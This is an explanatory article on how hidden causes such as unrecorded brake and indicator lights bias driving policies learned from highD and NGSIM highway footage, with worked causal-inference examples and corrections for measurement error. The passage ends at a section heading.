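# Learning a driving policy from highway footage: how hidden causes mislead the learner and how causal methods correct for them

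## What highway footage records and what a learner needs from it

A self-driving car needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation the car can sense. Engineers can write the rule by hand or train a machine-learning system to learn it from recordings of people driving. Recordings are cheap to collect because a camera above a motorway can film thousands of ordinary drivers in an afternoon, with no equipment installed in their cars.

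The human in the recording is the *driver*, and the system that trains on the recording is the *learner*. They don't have the same information. A driver brakes because the tail lights ahead came on, but the recording shows only that one car slowed down and that another car, a little behind it, slowed down too. From this the learner has to infer what braking does, or when to brake, and it can easily treat something that merely accompanied the driver's choice as an effect of that choice. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with this kind of mistake, offers several corrections. The research that applies them to highways relies heavily on two datasets, highD and NGSIM.

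### highD and NGSIM

highD (short for "highway drone dataset") comes from RWTH Aachen University in Germany. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, describe how they made it. A consumer quadcopter hovered beside motorways around Cologne and filmed about 420 metres of road at a time, in 4K resolution, at 25 frames per second. They made 60 recordings at six sites in 2017 and 2018, 16.5 hours in all, and got about 110,000 vehicles out of them, roughly 90,000 cars and 20,000 trucks. A neural network marks every pixel as vehicle or background, the software draws a box around each cluster of vehicle pixels, and a tracking step links the boxes from frame to frame. What comes out is a position, speed and acceleration for each vehicle (along the road and across it), its lane, its dimensions and class, and some figures about its neighbours, such as the distance and time gap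 to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision. A separate file lists lanes, signs and speed limits.

Researchers film from a drone because nobody on the road notices it. Krajewski and colleagues argue that drivers may mistake roadside sensors for speed cameras, and that a test car with conspicuous scanners may change how the people around it drive. Vehicles also don't hide one another when seen from above. The drawback is that the drone records each vehicle only briefly, and half of them are in view for less than 13.6 seconds.

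NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) is an older dataset, which the US government collected for traffic simulation rather than for self-driving cars. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), seven synchronized cameras on a 30-storey building in Emeryville, California, filmed about 500 metres of I-80 on 13 April 2005. For its *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), eight cameras on a 36-storey building in Los Angeles filmed 640 metres of the Hollywood Freeway on 15 June 2005. Each site yielded 45 minutes of data, which give every vehicle's position every tenth of a second. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) lists the information recorded for each I-80 vehicle: lane, position, speed, acceleration, length, type, and which vehicles are directly ahead and behind.

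Published counts of the vehicles in NGSIM differ. Krajewski and colleagues count 9,206 on the two highways, whereas Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, give 5,648 trajectories for I-80 and 6,101 for US 101, a total of 11,749. By either count, highD has about ten times as many vehicles.

The two datasets also differ in traffic. NGSIM recorded congestion building up, and no vehicle in it averages more than 75 km/h, although the speed limit is 105. In highD, typical speeds are 80 km/h for trucks and 120 for cars, and there is little slow traffic, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes. Krajewski and colleagues recorded highD only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so it gives a learner no examples of driving in rain or at night. Researchers still use both datasets as benchmarks. *SocialTraj*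 (2025), for instance, cuts them into eight-second clips and predicts the last five seconds from the first three.

### Errors in the recorded actions

The cameras measure only position. Speed and acceleration come from the differences between successive positions, and their accuracy matters because acceleration is often the action the learner is supposed to learn.

The speeds and accelerations in NGSIM are poor. Thiemann and colleagues show that if position errors are independent between readings, with standard deviation σ, the error in acceleration has standard deviation √6·σ/dt², where dt is the time between readings. At a tenth of a second, one centimetre of position error becomes about 2.4 m/s² of acceleration error, which is as much as fairly firm braking. Around 10% of the accelerations in the raw I-80 and US 101 files lie beyond ±3 m/s². Speeds also cluster at values about 0.7 m/s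 apart, which Thiemann and colleagues attribute to an unexplained processing step, since drivers are unlikely to all prefer the same speeds.

Their remedy is to smooth each series with a symmetric moving average, using a width of four seconds for acceleration. This average draws on readings from after each moment as well as before it, so the smoothed acceleration just before a driver brakes already contains a little of the braking. A traffic engineer can ignore this, but a learner that takes the smoothed value as an input gets information about the action it is supposed to predict, which it won't have on the road. highD has the same problem, because Krajewski and colleagues also smooth each track using all of its detections, including later ones.

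Smoothing doesn't correct the deeper faults in NGSIM, and Coifman and Li (2017) conclude in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* that no other cleaning of the reported data can either. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) overlaid the tracks on the I-80 video and found problems at almost every shockwave, the front of slowing cars that travels backwards through dense traffic. These problems therefore affect the record of drivers braking because the car ahead braked. The remedy is to extract the tracks again from the video. Krajewski and colleagues called the original recordings non-public in 2018, but the US Department of Transportation's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Open Data* (2022) offers both raw and processed video.

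highD is much cleaner. On test images the network found about 99% of the vehicles, and the mean position error against hand-made labels was below 3 centimetres in each direction. These are the makers' own figures, but NGSIM's boxes rarely match the shapes of the vehicles, and several hold almost nothing but road, so the ranking isn't in doubt.

### The missing lights

The variables above do not include vehicle lights. Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, say that highway drone recordings lack indicator lights, and Ruan and Di (2022), in *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning*, report that neither NGSIM nor highD properly records vehicle lights.

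The highD dataset loses information about vehicles' lamps during both filming and processing. Each pixel covers about 10 by 10 centimetres of road, so a lamp fills only a pixel or two, and the recording crew placed the drone to film as little of the vehicles' sides as possible. Even if a lamp does brighten a pixel, the software discards the pixel and keeps only the vehicle's bounding box. Going back to the video can repair only the loss from processing.

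*A POV-based Highway Vehicle Trajectory Dataset and Prediction Architecture* (2023) presents 338,000 trajectories filmed from several viewpoints, and *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) cites two more datasets from 2025, MiTra and Ubiquitous Traffic Eyes. A larger dataset or a different camera angle doesn't necessarily give the learner information about tail lights. A low camera may well film them, but the learner gets that information only if someone has labelled each lamp as on or off in every frame, so anyone planning to use a dataset has to check for those labels.

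### Three viewpoints

Etesami and Geiger use the term *sensor-shift* for the general problem that the driver, the observer's camera and the car that will use the policy all have different sensors. The table shows these differences for seven things that affect a braking or lane-change decision.

| | What the driver perceived | What the footage contains | What the deployed car senses |
|---|---|---|---|
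| **Speed** | Own speed from the dashboard, other cars' by eye | All vehicles' speeds, from positions; good in highD, noisy in NGSIM | Own speed directly, other cars' by radar, laser scanner and camera |
| **Gap** | A judgement by eye | A figure from positions | A measurement, less accurate with distance |
| **Indicator light** | Visible to a driver who looks | Nothing | Visible to a camera, if the software reads it |
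| **Brake light** | Visible to a driver who looks | Nothing | Visible to a camera, if the software reads it |
| **Horn** | Audible | Nothing | Audible only with a microphone |
| **Road surface** | Partly visible, partly a matter of feel | No measurement of grip; highD has sunny days only | Some clues, such as wheel slip |
| **Driver intention** | Own intention known, other drivers' a guess | Only the manoeuvre that followed | Own route known, other drivers' intentions a guess |

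The last column assumes a car with cameras, laser scanners and radar covering all sides, as Krajewski and colleagues envision for an automated-driving test vehicle. For lights, horn and road surface, the column lists what such hardware could detect, though an actual car may detect less.

The rows for lights are the most frustrating because the driver had this information and the deployed car can have it too, but the data contain no examples of a person reacting to it. The horn differs because a car without a microphone would gain nothing from footage with perfect sound. Some gaps in the table may be harmless. If a horn made a driver slow down but did not otherwise affect what happened next, a learner estimating the effect of slowing down can do without it. A gap matters if the missing thing influenced both the action and the outcome, which depends on what the footage is being used to learn.

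### Three uses of the footage

One use of the footage is to estimate *action effects*, such as what the surrounding cars will do if the car brakes now. A planner can then choose the available action with the best predicted result.

Another is to copy the driver. *Behaviour cloning* does this by supervised learning, in which the learner predicts the driver's action in each recorded situation and adjusts itself until its predictions fit. *Adversarial imitation* trains a policy until a classifier cannot tell its behaviour from the driver's. The policy has to produce behaviour of its own, so it needs somewhere to drive (normally a simulator), whereas behaviour cloning needs only the footage. Both methods rely on the expectation that if the driver does well, whoever imitates the driver will do well too. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) call this a hope in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved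 Confounders*.

The remaining use is *offline reinforcement learning*, which looks for the policy that collects the most reward. It learns only from a fixed dataset and never acts. highD and NGSIM contain no rewards, so someone has to write a scoring rule first, such as points for progress and a penalty for small gaps.

If the footage doesn't show a brake light, the predicted effect of braking can be wrong, a copied policy can brake at the wrong moment, and a recorded action can be credited or blamed for what the car ahead was going to do anyway.

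### A small causal diagram

A *causal diagram* is a graph whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. Here is one for a driver who follows another car:

```
K ───────────────────┐
│                    │
▼                    ▼
L ───────► A ──────► Y
           ▲         ▲
           │         │
           G ────────┘
```

K is the lead driver's decision to brake, and L is the lead car's brake light. G is the current speeds and gap, A is the following driver's action (braking or not), and Y is the gap two seconds later. The footage records G, A and Y, but not K or L. Zhang and colleagues use a similar diagram, in which the tail light itself has arrows into both the action and the reward.

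Each variable that has arrows coming in also has a *structural equation*, which sets its value from the variables at the other end of those arrows plus some noise:

- L = f₁(K, noise)
- A = f₂(G, L, noise)
- Y = f₃(A, G, K, noise)

Knowing which variables go into each function is already quite useful, even without knowing the functions themselves.

An *intervention*, written do(a), sets the action to a regardless of its usual causes. In the equations, we replace the line for A with A = a and leave the other lines unchanged. In the diagram, we remove the arrows into A.

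P(outcome | action) describes what happened to the gap in the clips where the driver braked. P(outcome | do(action)) describes what would happen to the gap if the car were made to brake in every clip, including those where the driver saw no reason to. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference in *Causal Machine Learning* with a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. Seeing that the sprinkler is on tells an observer something about the season, because the season affects when it runs, but turning it on by hand does not. In the highway clips where a driver chose to brake, the car ahead was often braking too, so the gap often shrank. A learner that mistakes the first probability for the second may conclude that braking closes gaps.

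The problem in the diagram comes from K, a *hidden common cause* (also called a confounder). This is an unrecorded factor that influences both the action, through the light, and the outcome. K creates a *backdoor path*, a non-causal connection between action and outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. That path is A ← L ← K → Y, and the diagram has a second one, A ← G → Y.

To *block* a path is to stop it from carrying a correlation, usually by conditioning on a variable along it, which means comparing only cases where that variable has the same value. The learner can block the path through G because speeds and gaps are recorded. The path through L and K stays open, but conditioning on the brake light alone would block it. If the data had a column for brake lights, which a camera can film, the learner could compare clips with the same speeds, gap and lamp state. The lead driver's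 decision, which no camera can film, could then remain hidden without doing any harm.

Conditioning on more variables can mislead the learner if one of them is a collider. A *collider* is a variable with two arrows into it on a path, as Y has in A → Y ← K. Such a path starts out blocked, and conditioning on the collider opens it. For example, highD labels "critical" manoeuvres, those with a very small time gap or time to collision, and a team might decide to train only on clips that end in one. Suppose the drivers can't see the lamp, so that at a given starting gap their braking is unrelated to the lead driver's. Selecting the clips this way makes the two correlated, because if a driver braked hard and the gap still ended up tiny, the lead car probably braked hard as well.

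Ruan and Di find that the current traffic situation is a collider, because it depends both on what the driver just did and on factors such as a slippery road. This collider is harder to avoid because almost any policy conditions on the current situation.

### Hidden causes, causal confusion and covariate shift

When a learned policy drives badly, people often confuse three different problems. The dataset is like a spreadsheet, with a row for each moment and a column for each recorded variable.

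When a common cause is hidden, the dataset has no column for it. More hours of footage from the same drone would add rows but not the missing column. The learner can fit the recorded data perfectly and still be wrong about the effect of an action.

*Causal confusion* is reliance on a recorded input that predicts the driver's action without causing it, and it can happen even when every relevant column is present. Braking lasts for many frames, so the best predictor of whether a driver is braking now is whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second ago. A learner can do very well on the recordings using little besides that input. In this case, deleting that column may improve the policy. Etesami and Geiger also distinguish causal confusion from the problem of hidden causes. The work on causal confusion that they discuss assumes that the imitator observes at least as much as the demonstrator,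 and their own work drops that assumption.

*Covariate shift* is a problem of missing rows. The policy reaches situations that are absent from the data, perhaps because small errors add up until the car is following at a distance that no recorded driver kept, or because it has started to rain. This can happen even when the learner has all the right columns and uses them correctly. Ruan and Di credit adversarial imitation with addressing the problem, since the policy explores while it trains. But exploration can't add a variable that is missing from the recordings, such as a brake light, so they also change the policy's inputs.

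In practice, the three problems interact. A learner whose data lacks the brake light is more likely to rely on the car's own past motion. This does no visible harm on recorded data, because a human always started the braking. The harm appears once the policy drives by itself, in situations that the data may not cover. If the car then hits the one ahead, the crash alone won't reveal which problem caused it.

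## How a missing indicator light distorts the estimated effect of braking

Etesami and Geiger use a motorway lane change to show how a learner can misjudge the effect of an action. A driver in the slower lane signals to pull out. The driver coming up behind in the faster lane sees the indicator and slows down, and the first driver moves over. A drone overhead records the slowing and the lane change but not the indicator.

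In this simplified example, the light is on exactly when the driver behind then slows down and the lead car then changes lanes. In every recorded clip, therefore, either the driver slows and the lead car changes lanes, or the driver keeps going and the lead car stays in its lane. A learner that treats P(lane change | acceleration) as the effect of accelerating concludes that the lead car will stay in its lane as long as the car behind doesn't slow down. A planner that relies on this conclusion can accelerate at any time, and will eventually do so beside a lead car that has already signalled and is about to pull out.

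The hidden common cause is the lead driver's plan to change lanes, but the indicator light can stand in for that plan here, as the brake light could in the earlier diagram.

### A worked example

Real drivers are less predictable than this, so the next example uses probabilities, with invented numbers. The lead car's indicator is on in 2,000 of 10,000 clips. The driver behind brakes in 90% of the clips with the light on, and in 10% of the others for unrelated reasons. If the light is on and the driver behind doesn't brake, some lead drivers decide not to merge after all, so merging becomes a little less likely.

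| Indicator | Driver behind | Clips | Merges | Share that merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Brakes | 1,800 | 1,440 | 0.80 |
| On | Doesn't brake | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Off | Brakes | 800 | 16 | 0.02 |
| Off | Doesn't brake | 7,200 | 144 | 0.02 |

The drone's file lacks the first column, so the learner has to pool the rows. It finds 264 merges in the 7,400 clips without braking, and 1,456 in the 2,600 clips with braking:

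- P(merge | no brake) = 264 / 7,400 ≈ 0.036
- P(merge | brake) = 1,456 / 2,600 = 0.56

Now suppose that someone sets the car's action in advance, without looking at the lead car. The indicator would be on in 20% of cases whichever action they chose, which gives the action effects:

- P(merge | do(no brake)) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.136
- P(merge | do(brake)) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.176

Braking raises the chance of a merge by 4 percentage points, but the estimate from the pooled footage is 52. The more dangerous error is in the chance of a merge without braking, which is nearly four times the pooled estimate. Clips without braking look safe because human drivers had already braked in most of the clips where the lead car was about to pull out.

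This error can reverse a decision. Suppose a merge in front of an unbraked car carries a penalty of 100 and braking carries a penalty of 5, whatever the lead car does. With the pooled figure, not braking has an expected penalty of 3.6, less than the 5 for braking, so the planner doesn't brake. With the action effect, the expected penalty of not braking is 13.6, so the planner should brake.

A car that can detect the indicator light can do better than always braking. When the light is on, the loss is 60 without braking and 5 with braking. When it is off, the loss without braking is 2. Braking only when the light is on therefore gives an average loss of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. The planner most needs the merge probability for each combination of action and light state, which Etesami and Geiger set out to recover.

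Real indicators are less informative than the one in the table. In *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024) studied 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg, using data logged inside the cars. Drivers indicated before starting the lane change in 59.9% of cases, only after starting it in 32.9%, and never in 7.2%. Eleven professional test drivers made nearly 40% of these lane changes. Habits also differ between places. Earlier studies that Jokhio and colleagues review found that drivers signalled in 44% of lane changes in Virginia, and in 92% in Ohio, where an observer sat in the passenger seat.

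In the invented table, the light is on before 91% of merges. Raising the probability of a merge when the light is off from 0.02 to 0.13 lowers that share to 60%, the Gothenburg figure. The pooled footage then gives an estimate of 0.143 for not braking, while the true value is 0.224. The estimate is still much too low, but both values now favour braking. A missing indicator biases the estimate in both versions, but whether the bias changes what the car does depends on the traffic and the costs.

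### If the recording included the light

With a column for the indicator, the learner could compute the action effect directly from the recordings:

P(merge | do(a)) = Σ P(merge | a, light) × P(light)

This sum over light on and light off is the *adjustment formula*, which produced 0.136 and 0.176. The pooled figure weights the same merge probabilities by P(light | a), the share of clips with a lit indicator among those where the driver took action a. That share is 69% in the braking clips and under 3% in the others, whereas the adjustment formula uses 20% for both.

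The formula works because the light accounts for every link between the driver's choice and the merge except the choice's own effect. Schulte and Poupart (2024) prove a general version of this in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. If the learner's data include every direct cause of the action, the ordinary conditional probability given those causes equals the probability under an intervention. The data need to include only the direct causes of the action, so they can omit many things that affect the outcome.

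A toy model from sport illustrates the failure. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and a shot goes in only if the shooter is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unfit. Half of all players are healthy and half of all goalkeepers are fit. A coach who can't see who is injured finds that half of the shots from close range go in. If the coach ordered a randomly chosen player near the goal to shoot, the chance of a goal would be only a quarter, because half of those players are injured. The recorded shots reflect the players' knowledge of their own health, just as recorded braking reflects what drivers saw.

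The problem would not arise if the learner had chosen the recorded actions itself. Schulte and Poupart argue that a learner that experiments has access to all the causes of its actions, so nothing hidden can influence both its exploratory choices and their results. A car that chose at random whether to brake would find 0.176 for braking and 0.136 for not braking. But a merging car would also cut it off in more than one in eight of the approaches where it didn't brake, which is why people want to learn this from footage.

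### Correcting for a detector with known errors

Suppose the original video shows the lamps and an engineer runs a light detector on it. The detector makes mistakes: it fires with probability 0.8 when the indicator is on and 0.1 when it is off. (These numbers are invented too.)

Using the detector's output in place of the light in the adjustment formula gives 0.048 for not braking and 0.395 for braking. Both are closer to the truth than the pooled figures, but they put the expected loss from not braking at 4.8, still just below the loss from braking. As Pearl (2012) explains in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, more footage wouldn't remove the bias, because conditioning on a noisy reading of a common cause leaves the backdoor path partly open.

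Knowing the error rates makes a full correction possible. Etesami and Geiger start from an equation that links what the camera recorded to what was true. Write x for the true state, r for the recorded reading, a for the action and z for the outcome:

P(z, a, r) = Σₓ P(r | x) × P(z, a, x)

The left side comes from the footage, P(r | x) gives the detector's error rates, and P(z, a, x) is unknown. The equation assumes that the reading depends only on the true state, so the error rates are the same whatever the driver does and whatever happens next.

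For clips in which the driver braked and the lead car merged, the footage gives a probability of 0.11536 with the detector firing and 0.03024 with it silent. Call the unknown probabilities p(on) and p(off). Then:

- 0.11536 = 0.8 × p(on) + 0.1 × p(off)
- 0.03024 = 0.2 × p(on) + 0.9 × p(off)

These are two equations with two unknowns. Solving them is the same as multiplying by the inverse of the matrix of error rates:

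- p(on) = (0.9 × 0.11536 − 0.1 × 0.03024) / 0.7 = 0.144
- p(off) = (0.8 × 0.03024 − 0.2 × 0.11536) / 0.7 = 0.0016

In 10,000 clips, that makes 1,440 merges with the light on and 16 with it off, as in the table. The learner repeats the calculation for the other three combinations of action and outcome to recover the rest of the table, then applies the adjustment formula. These steps do not determine whether the indicator was on in any particular clip. The 0.7 is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1, where 0.2 is the detector's miss rate and 0.1 is its false-alarm rate. If those rates added up to 1, the detector would carry no information and the matrix would have no inverse.

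Pearl warns that accurate sensors are still needed, because the corrected estimate varies more from sample to sample. To estimate how often the light is on and the driver doesn't brake, the learner needs about eight times as many clips with this detector as with a perfect one. In the unbraked clips, the detector fires correctly about 160 times and falsely about 720 times, so the learner has to subtract a large, noisy count of false alarms to find a small number of real signals.

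The error rates also have to be right. Suppose the engineer believes that the false-alarm rate is 0.05 when it is really 0.1. The calculation then puts the merge probability with the light on and no braking at 0.19 instead of 0.6, and the estimated effect of not braking falls to 0.063, less than half its true value. If the engineer instead believes that the rate is 0.13, the probability of an unbraked clip with the light on comes out at −0.012, which is impossible. Pearl points out that an impossible probability reveals a conflict between the data and the assumed errors. In this example, that check detects the overestimated rate but not the underestimated one, which makes not braking look safer than it is.

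Etesami and Geiger suggest getting the error rates from experiments on the sensor or from its physics. Someone could also watch a random sample of clips, mark the lamps by hand and count the detector's mistakes, the kind of check Pearl describes. If that is impossible, Pearl suggests trying a range of plausible rates and reporting the resulting range of effects.

Published results suggest that detectors can read the lights, but that their error rates vary between settings. In *TLD*, Chai, Mu and Xu (2024) labelled the tail lights of vehicles in 152,690 frames of driving video and trained several networks to classify them. The best network for turn signals recognised about 82% of left and right signals and 99.6% of vehicles that weren't signalling, so its false-alarm rate was far below the 10% in the example. But they split the images at random between training and testing. They had labelled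 much of the video at two frames per second, so pictures of the same car half a second apart may have appeared in both sets, which would make the measured accuracy too high.

Chai and colleagues say the task is hard because sunlight on a red lamp cover can look like a lit lamp, side lights at night are close to the brake lights, and other vehicles block the view. An indicator is also dark for part of every blink, so a single frame may show no light while the car is signalling. They therefore combine frames, counting a signal as on after 0.1 seconds of light and as off only after 0.6 seconds of darkness.

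Sunlight, darkness and traffic also affect how people drive. If a detector misses more indicators in dense traffic, and drivers brake more in dense traffic, its error rates differ between braking and non-braking clips. Pearl shows that the inversion still works if the engineer knows a separate matrix for each combination of action and outcome. To estimate these matrices, the engineer has to check the detector against hand-labelled clips of each combination, including the rare clips in which the light is on and nobody brakes.

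### When the recording has no information about the light

highD has no light detector to correct, because its published files don't include the drone's video of the vehicles. The learner then has one equation for two unknowns. For merges without braking, it is:

0.0264 = p(on) + p(off)

Any split of the 0.0264 between light on and light off fits the footage equally well. Etesami and Geiger's first algorithm describes all such solutions when the states and readings are discrete and there are fewer possible readings than states. It works in these steps:

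1. Find one solution that reproduces the recorded probabilities, ignoring the rule that probabilities can't be negative.
2. Use singular-value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to find every way of changing that solution without changing the recorded probabilities.
3. Move along these directions until enough entries reach zero, and keep the points where no entry is negative. These are the corners of the solution set.
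4. Take mixtures of the corners, which give all the remaining solutions.

In the example, the corners are (0.0264, 0) and (0, 0.0264), meaning that the light was on for all of these merges or for none of them. The unbraked clips without a merge can split just as freely, so P(merge | no brake, light on) can take any value from 0 to 1. The worst-case range for the average effect of not braking is 0.026 to 0.286. The expected cost of not braking is therefore between 2.6 and 28.6. Braking has an expected cost of 5, which falls inside that range, so the range doesn't determine which choice is better.

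So the method doesn't solve the paper's motivating problem, at least not from drone footage alone. It does show the set of answers that fit the footage, and that set gets smaller when the recording carries some information about the missing variable. Suppose the lamps can be off, indicating or flashing as hazard lights, and a detector reports only whether they are flashing. The learner then has two equations for three unknowns, so it still can't separate an indicator from hazard lights, but it can learn something about the case where the lamps are off.

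### Continuous measurements

Speeds and gaps take any value in a range, so a finite table of probabilities can't represent them. Etesami and Geiger say that the general continuous problem is very difficult, and they give an exact solution for linear relationships:

- R = F·X + noise
- Z = D·A + E·X + noise

R is the recorded reading, X the true state, A the action and Z the outcome, and any of them can be a list of numbers. F describes how the sensor mixes and scales the parts of the true state. D is the effect of the action, which the learner wants to know. The engineer must know F and the covariance matrix of the sensor noise, which gives the variance of the error in each reading and how the errors in different readings vary together.

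Their second algorithm relies on the noise being independent of everything else. Such noise inflates the variance of the reading, but it doesn't change how the reading varies together with the action or the outcome. The learner therefore computes all the variances and covariances from the recordings, subtracts the known noise from the reading's own variance, and runs an ordinary linear regression with the corrected figures. With a single reading and a single action, and with v = var(R) − var(noise), this becomes a formula that Pearl also derives:

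D = [cov(A, Z) − cov(A, R) × cov(R, Z) / v] / [var(A) − cov(A, R)² / v]

In another invented case, let X be how sharply the traffic ahead is slowing, in units that give it a variance of 1. The driver's deceleration is X plus personal variation, also with variance 1. The lead car's deceleration a moment later equals X, so the driver's braking has no effect on it. The camera records X with noise of variance 1. Regressing the lead car's deceleration on the driver's alone gives an estimated effect of 0.5. Adding the camera's noisy reading to the regression lowers the estimate to 0.33. Subtracting the noise first gives the correct value, 0.

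Etesami and Geiger prove that the algorithm returns the true D and E if the learner has the exact covariances, the reading has as many dimensions as the state, and F has an inverse. A recording without the indicator light doesn't meet the second condition because it has at least one dimension too few. The algorithm can correct for a variable that the camera measured badly, such as a noisy speed, but it can't replace one that the camera didn't measure.

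A linear model also describes a merge poorly. The equation gives braking the same effect, D, in every state, but in the invented table braking raises the chance of a merge by 0.2 when the light is on and has no effect when it is off. Even with the light fully recorded, a linear regression on the table would assign braking an effect of 0.04 in both cases. It would also predict a merge probability of 0.74 when the light is on and there is no braking, instead of the true 0.6. Linear models are more plausible for small changes in acceleration within a lane, and Etesami and Geiger test theirs in that setting.

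### An approximation by averaging

Inverting a matrix can be unstable, and a solution set is awkward to plan with. Etesami and Geiger therefore offer a simpler approximation, which uses only averages of quantities that the learner already has:

P̃(z | x, a) = Σᵣ P(z | r, a) × P(r | x)

For each possible reading, the learner looks up how often the outcome followed the action in the recordings. It then averages these frequencies, weighting each by how likely the sensor is to produce that reading in state x. The learner must again know the sensor's error rates, but it doesn't have to invert them.

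With the light detector, the approximation gives a merge probability of 0.105 when the light is on and the car doesn't brake. The true value is 0.6. With the light off, it gives 0.034 instead of 0.02. A planner with the costs above would still make the right choice in both cases, since 10.5 is more than 5 and 3.4 is less, but by a much smaller margin than it should. Without any detector, the approximation gives 0.036 whether the light is on or off, so the planner doesn't brake even when the light is on.

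Etesami and Geiger prove a limit on the error:

KL(P(Z | X, A) ‖ P̃(Z | X, A)) ≤ I(X; Z | A, R)

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The right side is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the true state would improve a prediction of the outcome already based on the action and the reading. If each state always produces its own distinct reading, knowing the true state adds nothing to the prediction, and the approximation is exact.

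In the example, the divergence is about 0.07 bits and the limit is about 0.10. Both are averages over the situations in the recordings, so errors in rare situations have little effect on them. Only 2% of the clips show a car not braking behind a lit indicator, but the divergence there is about 1 bit, ten times the limit on the average. The approximation can therefore be unsafe for planning even when the limit is small, because a planner has to consider the actions that careful drivers avoided.

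The limit is also hard to compute because it depends on the hidden state. For discrete variables, Etesami and Geiger give a looser limit that depends only on the sensor's error rates. It equals the uncertainty about the state that would remain after the reading if the true states occurred with the least favourable frequencies. For this detector it is about 0.6 bits, which is too loose to be of much use.

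### What the experiments tested

Etesami and Geiger tested the linear algorithm and the averaging approximation on highD, but not on lane changes or indicators. They say in a footnote that they left the lights out because they had no ground truth for them. They chose situations in which one car follows another in the same lane, less than 50 metres apart and at 80 km/h or more. Unlike in the lane-change example, the recorded driver whose action matters is in front. The action is the lead car's acceleration, and the outcome is the follower's acceleration 1.5 seconds later. The state consists of the distance, the speeds and the follower's current acceleration.

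The researchers then deliberately degraded the data by multiplying the state by a random matrix and adding Gaussian noise, which produced an artificial recording with exactly known errors. They trained each method on up to 20,000 of these degraded samples, measured the squared error of its predictions on 1,000 separate samples with the true state, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions with different data and noise.

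With short samples, the linear algorithm's estimates vary more than those of the averaging approximation, but with long enough samples, it predicts better. This fits Pearl's warning, since the correction removes bias but increases variance. For comparison, the researchers plot these results alongside a lower limit, the error that the learner could reach if it saw the true state during training.

The experiment provides important evidence that the algorithm works on real accelerations, which may not follow a linear equation exactly. It is a weaker test of the sensor model, because the researchers generated the noise to match the assumptions and gave the algorithm the correct error figures. The test samples also come from ordinary recorded driving. If both drivers could see a queue ahead, both would slow down, and a method that wrongly attributed the follower's slowing to the lead car would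 still predict the recorded accelerations well. Only an experiment in which someone sets the lead car's acceleration could reveal that mistake.

The imitation experiment includes an indicator in a simulated lane-change scene. The driver sees a speed of 40, 45, 50, 55 or 60 km/h and whether the lead car's indicator is on. If it is on, the driver slows by 5 km/h. Otherwise, the driver keeps the same speed or speeds up by 5 km/h. The imitator's training data contain the driver's actions and a noisy speed (noise variance 0.25), but omit the indicator. After training, the imitator receives both the speed and the indicator's state, as the driver did.

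If the imitator has the same sensors as the driver, its best policy is the driver's own, which must be worked out from recordings that don't show the indicator light. This requires solving the same kind of equation, with the driver's view in place of the true state, and there are again many solutions. Etesami and Geiger choose among them by adding a criterion that restricts speeding up when the indicator is on and slowing down when it is off. They compare the resulting policy with the driver's true policy and with an averaging approximation, at 50 km/h and for several sample sizes.

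The result depends heavily on that criterion. The simulated footage can show how often the driver slowed at each speed, but the idea that drivers slow down for indicators comes from the researchers. An engineer who knows how people respond to indicators ought to use that knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show that a learner can discover the role of an indicator from footage that omits it.

### What the deployed car can see

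To estimate the effects of actions, Etesami and Geiger also assume that the deployed car observes the full state. They consider this a good approximation to many real situations. It also simplifies the problem, because the car can then look up the outcome for its current state. A car that reads lights with a camera doesn't quite meet this assumption.

Suppose the deployed car has the same imperfect detector as before, and the learner has recovered the correct table. When the detector is silent, the indicator is still on in about 5% of cases. The chance of a merge without braking is then 0.051, so not braking costs 5.05, slightly more than braking. The car should therefore brake even when it detects no signal, although not braking would cost only 2 if the car could see for certain that the indicator was off. The uncorrected footage would mislead it here too. The lead car merged in only 2.4%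 of recorded clips with a silent detector and no braking, because the human drivers saw most of the indicators that the detector missed and braked for them.

The 5% figure also depends on how often lead cars signal on the roads where the car will drive. An engineer can measure a detector's error rates in advance, but the signalling studies suggest that how often drivers signal may differ between countries.

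Etesami and Geiger allow the deployed car's sensors to differ from the drone's if the engineer knows the characteristics of both. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies imitation when measurement errors change between training and use, for instance because a car has a differently calibrated camera or drives in worse weather. Bo and Ghassami show that a policy fitted to the raw readings can then be wrong even though the driver still decides the same way, and that more demonstrations don't remove the bias. Their method uses proxies instead of known error rates.

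One of their examples is the grip between tyres and road. An experienced driver judges grip from how the wheels have just behaved and brakes earlier on a slippery surface. The car gets only rough signs of grip, such as wheel slip, so however well it reads the indicators, it never observes the full state that Etesami and Geiger assume.

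## Learned traffic models that expect other cars to make room

A planner considering a lane change must predict how the other cars will respond. It proposes several trajectories for its own car, runs a traffic model on each, scores the predicted futures for safety and progress, and keeps the trajectory with the best score. The traffic model usually learns from recordings of human drivers, so it can treat correlations as causal effects when predicting the movements of several cars over several seconds.

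Simpler models predict where other cars will go using only their past movements. A planner that relies on such a model can get stuck beside dense traffic, because the model never predicts that another driver will open a gap in response to the planner's car. Researchers therefore began giving the model the car's planned trajectory as an extra input, and they call prediction with this input *conditional behaviour prediction*.

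### The plan as evidence

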